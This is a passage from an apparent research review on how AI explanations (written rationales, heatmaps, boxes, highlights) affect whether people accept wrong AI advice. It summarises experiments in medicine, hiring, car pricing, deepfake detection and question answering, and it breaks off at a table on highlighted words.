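Fok and Weld checked their idea against 29 results from earlier experiments. For each result, they asked whether people given AI advice and explanations were more accurate than both people alone and the AI alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and the assisted people were more accurate in all five. Of the other 24 cases, 21 clearly showed no such advantage. The remaining three did, but people performed as well without the explanations. Four of the five verifiable explanations were written rationales and one was a highlighted maze path, so text can be verifiable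 too. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified published experiments whose outcomes they could already see, so it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the outcomes.

Fok and Weld's argument is least favourable to feature attributions, which show what influenced the AI rather than whether its answer is right. The AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which makes the error look sensible. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the person may then reject good advice. Even if they don't, they still have to solve the task from scratch. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A doctor who can confirm a fracture at the place the AI marks has good reason to accept the diagnosis, even if the AI reached it another way.

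*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) offers some support. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with feature-based explanations were less accurate than people working without AI. The advice itself may have caused some of this harm, since the comparison group saw neither advice nor explanations. Across all cases, people who saw similar past examples did better than they or the AI did alone, but people who saw feature-based explanations did not.

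*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a later reanalysis of experiments, tested whether explanations gave people useful information they didn't already have. Most types of explanation offered almost none for judging whether a text was positive or negative, so there was little reason to expect them to help. Three types reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive text. This is a partial exception to Fok and Weld's argument, because readers usually can't verify that a text is deceptive. But people may have improved only because they followed a good AI more often, and neither of the experiments on deceptive reviews that Fok and Weld list found that people with explanations beat the AI.

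Later experiments with more checkable tasks have given the cost-benefit account some support. In one of two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with an AI's suggestions. Full explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions the most, and partial ones reduced it less. Explanations may have helped because fluent readers can often tell whether a correction is right once they know the reason for it.

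Explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand may be uncommon in practice. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, for *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, that developers have few techniques for producing them. The effort also depends on an explanation's content. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) had 271 prospective physicians use different kinds of explanation for COVID-19 X-rays and found large differences in mental effort, speed and performance. Explanations of single cases gave the best balance of the three. The study didn't measure over-reliance or compare pictures with text.

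### Hard mazes and hard judgements

In the mazes, highlighting helped only when the task was hard, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In June 2023, they asked 200 participants to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most for and against that answer. The AI correctly classified 14 of the 19 biographies that each participant judged with its help.

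Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here, a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if answers are spread evenly across the five professions. Scores for the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

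On the easy biographies, people accepted more wrong advice without highlighting than with it, but the benefit of highlighting shrank as difficulty increased. According to the fitted model, the odds of accepting wrong advice on the easiest biography were about 2.4 times as high without highlighting. The odds were equal at a difficulty of about 0.5, and above that highlighting seemed to make over-reliance slightly worse.

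The statistical evidence for this pattern is modest (p = .039), and the apparent harm on the hardest biographies is only a trend. Most difficulty scores were between 0.4 and 0.5, so few biographies were really easy. In a separate analysis by difficulty group, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two conditions in how much wrong advice shifted people's answers away from those they gave without AI.

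The conflict with the maze experiments arises mostly because "hard" means something different in each task. A hard maze takes more work than an easy one but has a definite answer that anyone can recognise. Biographies are hard when the evidence fits several professions, even though they take no longer to read. In the cost-benefit condition, highlighting a path through a hard maze greatly reduces the effort of checking, while accuracy with checking stays high. Checking an ambiguous biography may take little effort, but it hardly improves accuracy because readers don't know what would show that the AI is wrong. For example, highlighting "patients" and "lectures" in a biography doesn't settle whether the person is a physician or a professor.

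Many medical decisions involve both a long search and a difficult judgement. Finding a tiny fracture in a large set of scans is like solving the hard maze, because an explanation that points to the fracture saves a long search and a trained clinician can then confirm it. Deciding whether a vague shadow is an infection or a tumour is like judging the hard biography, because neither a heatmap nor a sentence naming the shadow would help much. An easier format reduces over-reliance only if the user could recognise the error after finding it.

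### Explanations as a sign of competence

Over-reliance might also have little to do with checking. An explanation may persuade people that the AI is competent and that the outcome is its responsibility rather than theirs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that this can happen even when people process the explanation as its designers intended.

In March 2025, researchers used the usual two-step design to ask 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw explanations based on SHAP scores alongside the AI's answers. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback. Afterward, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

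People who found the AI's reasoning clearer tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave higher ratings on either measure switched from right answers to wrong ones more often. Among people who gave the same ratings, however, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer of these switches. Overall, perceived clarity was associated with more switches from right to wrong (+0.17), because the associations through trust in the AI's competence (+0.21) and through responsibility (+0.22) together outweighed the direct association (−0.26). Neither rating was clearly associated with switching from wrong answers to right ones.

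The experiment gives only limited support to the causal account, because the researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to make sense of their own behaviour. Seeing an explanation was also only weakly correlated with switching to a wrong answer (0.105), trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100). With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone read the explanations, so it can't establish that the effect occurs in people who read them.

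### How to tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts could both be true, because they concern different influences on whether people check the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on how an explanation changes the effort of checking. In Matschak and colleagues' account, an explanation makes the AI seem more accurate, so users expect to gain less from checking. It also makes users feel less responsible, so being right is less rewarding to them personally. Either change would lead people to accept more wrong advice.

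The accounts differ most clearly on explanations that take too much effort to check. Under the cost-benefit account, such an explanation should have about the same effect as none, since people can ignore it. If explanations signal competence, it should increase over-reliance. In the maze experiments, people who received written paths over-relied about as much as people who received only the AI's answer, which favours the cost-benefit account. But written directions may not look very impressive, and the researchers had deliberately played down anything that might raise trust, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions". A fluent paragraph of medical reasoning might signal competence more strongly.

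A better experiment would vary the effort of checking and the AI's apparent competence separately. Some participants would see the AI's evidence marked on the case, while others would have to find it from a description. Within each group, half would read a plainly worded explanation and half would read the same content in expert-sounding language. If only effort matters, marking the evidence should reduce over-reliance and the wording should make no difference. If apparent competence matters, expert-sounding wording should increase over-reliance even when checking is easy.

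The researchers would also need to know whether people had checked the explanation. Matschak and colleagues suggest tracking eye and mouse movements, which could show whether people compared the explanation with the case. Comparing people who chose to read the explanation with those who didn't would be misleading, since careful people probably both read and check more. Randomly assigning some participants to answer a question about the explanation before they decide would be better. If they still accept more wrong advice than people who saw no explanation, the reason can't be that they didn't read it.

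Telling participants the AI's true accuracy and giving them enough practice to believe it would also help. An explanation could then do little to change their view of the AI's general competence, so any remaining difference between formats would more likely come from the effort of checking. Changing who is responsible for the outcome would be less informative, because both accounts imply that people check more when they have more to lose.

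## Why written explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice

Written explanations often make people more willing to follow an AI, and in several experiments this happened whether the AI was right or wrong. The most direct comparison of text with pictures is the chest X-ray trial by Kayser and colleagues, in which doctors and medical students accepted more wrong advice with a written rationale than with a heatmap, although they preferred the rationale.

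### The chest X-ray trial

The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists, so they knew enough to disagree with the AI and still had reason to consult it. Kayser and colleagues told them that each of the four conditions used a different AI, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers also doubled the pay of the top 20% of participants, which gave them a reason to check the advice.

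The three radiologists who rated the explanations also decided whether each suggestion was right. For a wrong suggestion, they rated how well the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to it. A rationale for a false suggestion of pneumonia could therefore score well by describing a real shadow in the right place. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations:

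| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Suggestion right | Confusing | Convincing |

Someone who judges advice by its explanation should do well with revealing and convincing explanations, because their quality matches the quality of the advice, and badly with misleading and confusing ones.

Accuracy across all cases didn't differ reliably between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. That means they accepted six or seven more of every 100 wrong suggestions. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

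Text explanations were most harmful when they were misleading. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI's wrong suggestion than they were with no explanation. When explanations were confusing, the same readiness to agree helped participants because the AI was right. Their accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a heatmap, and 5.7 points higher than with text and a heatmap together.

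When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, estimated accuracy was 76.5% with text alone, about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with both text and a heatmap. Participants apparently used the quality of a heatmap as a clue to the quality of the advice, which lowered their accuracy with heatmaps by 4.9 points when the two didn't match. Text showed neither effect. Participants who correctly rejected a suggestion also rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct they were, but didn't do so for text. A false detail in a sentence may be harder to notice than a heatmap that highlights the shoulder when the suggestion is pneumonia.

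These differences are fairly small. Each participant saw only six wrong suggestions per condition, so a 7.3-point difference is less than half a case per person. Some effects lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, although the benefit of combining text with a heatmap remained when explanation and advice matched. The evidence that text increases over-reliance comes mainly from comparisons with heatmaps. Compared with no explanation, text reliably increased agreement with wrong advice only when the rationale was misleading.

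The trial also does not separate the effect of format from the effect of content, since a written rationale can contain more specific truths and more specific errors than a heatmap. For this reason, Kayser and colleagues warn against comparing correctness scores across different types of explanation.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanation helped them most. On average, they ranked text first (1.85, where 1 is best), followed by text and heatmap together (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the heatmap alone (3.11). They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

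### Why text might persuade

Fluent sentences may make an AI seem competent. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people rely too much on text because it sounds assertive or human. Text also gives readers a reason to agree with the advice. A doctor who is unsure about a shadow and reads that it "may represent pneumonia" might not look for reasons to disagree. Text may also fail to direct readers to evidence they can inspect, since a sentence can mention a shadow without showing exactly where it is, while a heatmap at least marks an area.

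The trial didn't vary any of these separately, but its results are relevant to all of them. Participants thought the AI with text was highly accurate, which fits the idea that text makes an AI seem competent. However, they ranked the combination almost as highly as text and accepted fewer errors with it, so a good impression probably isn't the whole explanation.

The harm from misleading rationales fits the idea that text gives people a ready-made argument, because these rationales described findings that would be relevant to the wrong diagnosis. But text also increased agreement when the rationale was poor, so the argument didn't have to be good.

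Adding a heatmap helped, which suggests that text alone gives readers too little to inspect. With both, a doctor can read about a shadow and check the marked area for it. The heatmap might also expose an error by contradicting the text, for instance by highlighting the other lung. Extra time doesn't explain the benefit, because participants took almost as long with text alone (42.8 seconds) as with both (43.1). The trial didn't record where they looked, so it is unclear how they used the two together.

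In a later experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested persuasion more directly by varying how persuasive a language model's explanations were. According to the abstract, which Science to Startup reproduces, the degree of persuasiveness made no meaningful difference. This is evidence against the idea that more persuasive wording does more harm. But the experiment focused on how well people made decisions, and overall performance can stay the same if persuasive text leads people to follow both right and wrong advice more often.

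The paper also describes earlier work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood the AI's reasoning better, but the stories didn't affect how often users' decisions agreed with the AI's.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right, and people may then reject good advice. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of error in an experiment with 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds. Participants identified a bird in a photograph, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. Each person saw twelve birds, three for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation.

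Some participants read a description of the bird, and others saw the three photographs the AI ranked as most similar. The researchers counted a description as correct if it fitted the species the AI named, even if that species was wrong. An incorrect description contained a factual error, such as giving a grey head to a species that doesn't have one. An incorrect set of photographs included at least two birds of other species.

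Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. They conclude that designers should consider errors in explanations as well as errors in advice.

The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it matched the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong, so a correct explanation can mislead people. If the AI mistakes one warbler for another and accurately describes the species it named, the description supports the mistake. Readers can notice the mistake only by comparing the description with the bird in the photograph. In another case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its example photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted these photographs as an incorrect explanation because they didn't match the AI's answer, but an attentive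 birder could have used them to correct it.

### Following more advice, good and bad

Written explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them recognise errors, by making them follow a fairly accurate AI more often. This probably happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In that experiment, 240 people used photographs and specifications to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75% of the listings, and half of the participants also read its reasons.

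The reasons raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, though the 95% confidence interval ran from no effect to 33%. Participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time with reasons and 69.9% without. They also rejected wrong advice 2.3 points less often with reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. The net effect depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = p × (extra right advice followed) − (1 − p) × (extra wrong advice followed)

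p is the share of cases where the AI is right. With the experiment's figures, the change is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 percentage points. The gain came entirely from people following correct advice more often, so it is weak evidence that they checked the reasons.

Other additions to the advice had a similar effect. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When these two assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation anyway, even though both assessments came from the same model.

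*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer disadvantage of text explanations for people without medical training. According to Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The 623 lay participants decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw twelve images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows, in percentage points, how their accuracy with AI differed from their accuracy without it.

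| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text looks best in the last column only because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size but the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, text would do worse than the prediction alone. Wrong advice did more harm with text than with the prediction alone, a difference that was statistically significant but uncertain (p = .035).

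As in the chest X-ray trial, text was effective even when it was poor. When the advice was right but the explanation was low-quality, lay participants' accuracy was 11.7 points higher with text than with a heatmap. The text rarely invented signs of disease, and more often applied real medical criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. One explanation supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by noting that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Unusual but harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, so a reader could confirm the observation and still reach the wrong conclusion.

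Primary care physicians were less vulnerable to wrong advice. In a second experiment, 153 of them named the skin disease in a photograph, choosing from far more possibilities than in the first. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians benefited from AI support and resisted its errors when they read text explanations. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Text also brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, but it widened the gap for lay participants when the AI was wrong.

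Medical knowledge may explain the difference between physicians and lay people, but the two groups did different tasks, and Xu and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. In the chest X-ray study, text increased participants' acceptance of wrong advice even though they had medical training, possibly because they saw the advice before answering. In the skin disease experiments, both physicians and lay people did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before answering.

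### Screening new ideas

Written explanations may be especially persuasive when people have little time and no definite way to check an answer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 evaluators who screened 48 early-stage innovations alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. From 3,002 decisions, the researchers concluded that the rationales increased reliance on the AI rather than strengthening people's own judgement.

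The problem was worst when the AI recommended rejection. According to a summary by the technology company Okoone, the researchers compared evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. Recommendations alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but recommendations with rationales didn't. Evaluators who read a rationale for rejection turned down more ideas that the experts would have advanced. Lane and colleagues also report that rationales may increase the rejection of unconventional ideas with high potential.

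Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not its recommendation came with a rationale, compared with 54% when they saw no recommendation. Most of the rise in agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself. The rationale seems to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed, and an overall agreement rate would not show that change.

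A language model can also easily justify rejecting an idea, because almost any new project has some weakness to describe. Evaluators can't check this argument the way they could check a path through a maze, because nobody yet knows whether the idea will succeed. For the same reason, the experiment can't establish which decisions were right. The four experts may also have misjudged some of the ideas.

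An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), found that AI rationales influenced evaluators' subjective assessments at every level of expertise, which suggests that experience offers limited protection.

### How the text is laid out

Two texts can recommend the same answer but explain it very differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases to diagnose in their own words. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw one type of GPT-4 output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

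Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw the ranked list were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The next table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or its first choice if they saw a list.

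| GPT-4's output | Little or no explanation | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether they read step-by-step reasoning or almost no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning had its clearest advantage when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was flawed. Radiologists followed these diagnoses 94.0% of the time, either because they overlooked the flaws or because they recognised that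 the diagnosis was right despite them.

The layouts also changed GPT-4's accuracy. Its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in 15 when it gave little explanation, and in 13 when it ranked its answers. The groups therefore saw different errors, some of which may have been easier to catch. The step-by-step advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every layout or wrong in every layout, but this also excluded the cases where the layout could matter most.

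The ranked list may have misled radiologists by looking complete. Someone who sees five named diseases might choose among them instead of considering a sixth. Length can't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step arguments 189. Text about several options can also help. Students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did best on logic questions when they read about every option, but those questions already limited them to four answers.

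*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts of text on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. GPT-5 wrote all the explanations, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in every layout. They then inserted one error into some of the explanations. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, tried to find the step that contained the error. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct explanation.

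| Layout | False alarms | Found the wrong step | Chosen as best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no worked steps | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

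Simple step-by-step reasoning had the best results on both measures of error detection, but slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Participants said they would rely most on the simple steps (4.04 out of 5), though the study didn't observe whether they followed the answers.

These figures are rough. Each person judged one problem in all six layouts, so there were at most 50 judgements per layout, divided between correct and altered explanations. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent only two and five false alarms. The factual problems contained errors in only two of the layouts, so the layouts weren't tested in quite the same way. GPT-5 also wrote a new explanation for each layout, so wording and detail varied too.

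Lim and colleagues come unusually close to measuring whether readers noticed the whole explanation or its parts. They asked participants where the reasoning changed direction, which they call a global cue, and which steps mattered most, which they call local cues. With the template, 64% of answers identified a change of direction, compared with 58% for simple steps. But participants agreed less about which step mattered most, scoring 0.11 with the template and 0.30 with simple steps on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

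This hints that visible structure draws attention to a text's overall organisation without making its important parts clearer. However, agreement between readers doesn't directly measure how each person processed the text, and the questions were about the explanation rather than the problem. So the result doesn't show whether a written explanation would make a doctor look at an X-ray globally or locally.

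### When written reasons help

Readers can find an error most easily when the text contains everything they need to recognise it. In Lim and colleagues' arithmetic problems, readers could recalculate each step. To check a written explanation of an X-ray, they have to find the relevant area of the image and know what to look for. This difference fits the cost-benefit account of checking, and it may also explain why text seemed to help Cohen and colleagues' students more on logic questions than on visual puzzles.

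To recognize wrong advice, readers also need to know what evidence would count against it. A dermatologist would know that asymmetry counts against advice that a mole is harmless, but a lay person might not. Such knowledge can't help much if the case offers no clear evidence either way, as with an untested innovation.

The AI's accuracy affects whether persuasion looks like a benefit. Used-car buyers and lay people judging moles became more accurate overall with text explanations, because they followed an AI that was right at least 75% of the time. With the chest X-ray AI, which was right 70% of the time, the gains and losses from text roughly cancelled out. An AI can also be accurate on average but unreliable for a particular group of patients, who would bear most of the harm.

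Finally, results depend on what researchers compare the text with. Radiologists were far less likely to follow wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step arguments than when they saw ranked lists, but no less likely than when they saw a diagnosis with little explanation. In the chest X-ray trial, rationales did worst in comparison with heatmaps. A study that compares only two kinds of explanation can therefore show which is better without showing that either helps people catch more errors than the advice alone.

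The experiments differ in several of these respects at once, so they can't establish which matters most. In the chest X-ray trial, medically trained readers saw a moderately accurate AI's claims about images. In the study of reasoning layouts, students saw problems they could solve from the text, and the researchers had placed the errors in a single step.

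## How heatmaps, boxes and highlights affect reliance

Doctors in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray trial accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a heatmap than with a written rationale. The rationales may have done more harm than the heatmaps, so this result doesn't show that heatmaps help people catch errors. Other experiments have compared marks on an image or text with different pictures or with no explanation. Marks sometimes help people accept good advice, but there is little evidence that they help people reject bad advice.

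### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

In one experiment, 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. For each case, they read a short clinical note and examined the X-ray, then saw advice they were told came from an AI that performed as well as experts. They could accept the advice, edit it, or discard it and write their own diagnosis. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice and the explanations, and the advice was wrong in two cases.

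Some physicians saw the X-ray with boxes around the areas that supported the AI's suggested diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Both formats were visual, so the experiment can't show whether pictures work better than text. The researchers call the boxes "local" explanations and the examples "global" explanations, referring to their scope.

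| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Accuracy was clearly higher with boxes when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with boxes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so boxes could still do substantial harm. If they lower accuracy by 2.5 points when the advice is wrong, they would improve overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. If they lower it by 11 points, the AI would have to be right more than about 60% of the time for boxes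 to help.

When the advice was wrong, physicians got about three-quarters of the cases wrong with either format, even though they had looked at the X-ray first. Every physician received both advice and an explanation, so it is unclear how many of these errors either one caused.

When the AI's advice was right, boxes reliably improved radiologists' accuracy only if the stated confidence was below 80%, and other physicians' accuracy only if it was 80% or higher. Each suggestion's confidence level was chosen at random between 65% and 94%. The researchers suggest that radiologists distrusted example images shown with low confidence, while the other physicians were easily swayed by boxes shown with high confidence. But the researchers also made the boxes tighter and the examples more typical at high confidence, so the difference may have come from the images rather than the stated confidence.

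The format had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. They may therefore not have noticed that the format affected their accuracy.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly a physician's diagnosis came to match the advice. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers see as a warning that boxes may increase over-reliance. However, the measure combines agreement with speed, and physicians decided faster with boxes. Their scores could rise even if they accepted wrong advice no more often. The result is therefore weak evidence that boxes make people accept more wrong advice, though it is good evidence that boxes save time.

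Unlike the highlighted paths in the maze experiments, a box around a harmless shadow gives no definite sign of an error.

### How accuracy can rise without better-calibrated reliance

Visual explanations also had mixed effects on people trying to spot deepfakes. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested a representative sample of 381 UK residents, who judged images of faces with an AI's help. The explanations raised accuracy and trust but did not improve calibrated reliance, and people still often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

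As with the used-car listings, accuracy may have risen simply because people followed more of the advice. The invented numbers below show how this could happen with an AI that judges 80 of 100 faces correctly.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct answers in total | 66 | 72 |

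People get six more faces right with explanations, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. They follow correct advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice, with or without explanations.

The actual experiment may have worked differently. An explanation that marks a badly drawn ear could help someone see for themselves that a face is fake. But if people could answer only "real" or "fake", explanations can't have made both kinds of error more common, because that would have lowered accuracy.

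A smaller experiment on detecting fake faces didn't find a reliable gain even in accuracy. *The impact of neural network visualizations on user decision making*, a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, compared people working alone with people who saw an AI's score, with or without a heatmap. People working alone scored 67% on F1, which combines how many fakes they caught with how often they were right when they called a face fake. AI assistance didn't reliably improve this score overall.

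### Wrong advice in hiring

A heatmap might fail to help because it is hard to read or because people are in a hurry. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in three experiments with 791 students. Participants read 16 two-page CVs and judged whether each applicant met the criteria for a management job. Half of the applicants did, and the AI's advice was right 75% of the time.

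In the first experiment, participants had 60 seconds per CV, and some saw a heatmap that shaded the words most important to the AI. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming, and many complained of time pressure, so the second experiment removed the time limit. The third replaced the heatmap with a bar for each job criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The researchers hoped this would expose contradictions, such as a CV with only green bars that the AI judged unsuitable.

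The table shows the share of correct decisions. The last column combines participants who saw explanations with those who saw only the advice.

| Experiment | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Bars | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |

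Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with no advice, and neither heatmaps nor bars reliably reduced this harm. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with a heatmap as without one in the first experiment, but 0.75 times as high in the second. Bars made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.07). None of the three odds ratios was statistically significant.

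The bars did raise people's confidence in their decisions, but only when the advice was wrong. In those cases, people who saw bars were about a third of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw only the advice. People who received wrong advice without bars were less confident than those who received no advice, so they seem to have sensed a problem. The bars apparently removed this useful doubt without improving accuracy.

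### Matching hotel rooms

Heatmaps also made little difference when people had to compare images. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested them in TraffickCam, a search engine that helps human trafficking investigators identify a hotel from a photograph of a room. The AI ranks similar photographs from a large database, and the user decides which ones show the same hotel. Some participants could open a heatmap showing which parts of two photographs led the AI to rate them as similar.

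Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels for each of four photographs. They scored 1 if the correct hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second, and so on down to 0 if it was missing. Almost everyone had a perfect score on the two easy photographs. On the two hard ones, participants with heatmaps averaged 0.69 and those without averaged 0.63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with heatmaps took 180 seconds and those without took 162, but this difference wasn't reliable either. Confidence didn't clearly differ between the groups.

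The experiment by Wazzan and colleagues was too small to rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps. They analysed 45 people, only 19 of whom had heatmaps. They had excluded seven people who never opened a heatmap, so assignment to the two groups was no longer strictly random. The scores also don't measure how often people accepted a wrong match because the AI had ranked it highly.

Several participants said they used the heatmap to confirm a match they had already noticed. A heatmap used this way can make someone surer of a decision but will rarely change it.

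Wazzan and colleagues review earlier experiments that were no more encouraging. In one, saliency maps reduced users' accuracy by 10%. In another, they made people worse at telling apart very similar kinds of image. In a third, visual explanations raised people's confidence but didn't consistently help them distinguish the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

### Highlighted words in question answering

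Highlights over text might work better, because readers can check an answer directly against the passage. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people short passages, each with a question and an answer they believed came from an AI. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Some saw no explanation, and others saw highlighted words or a written explanation. The next table covers the groups that worked on the highlighting questions, each with 15 or 16 people.

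| Highlighted words | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients, an attribution method | 80.8% |
| Words chosen by conservative LRP, another attribution method | 72.5% |
| Words chosen by people | 71.9% |
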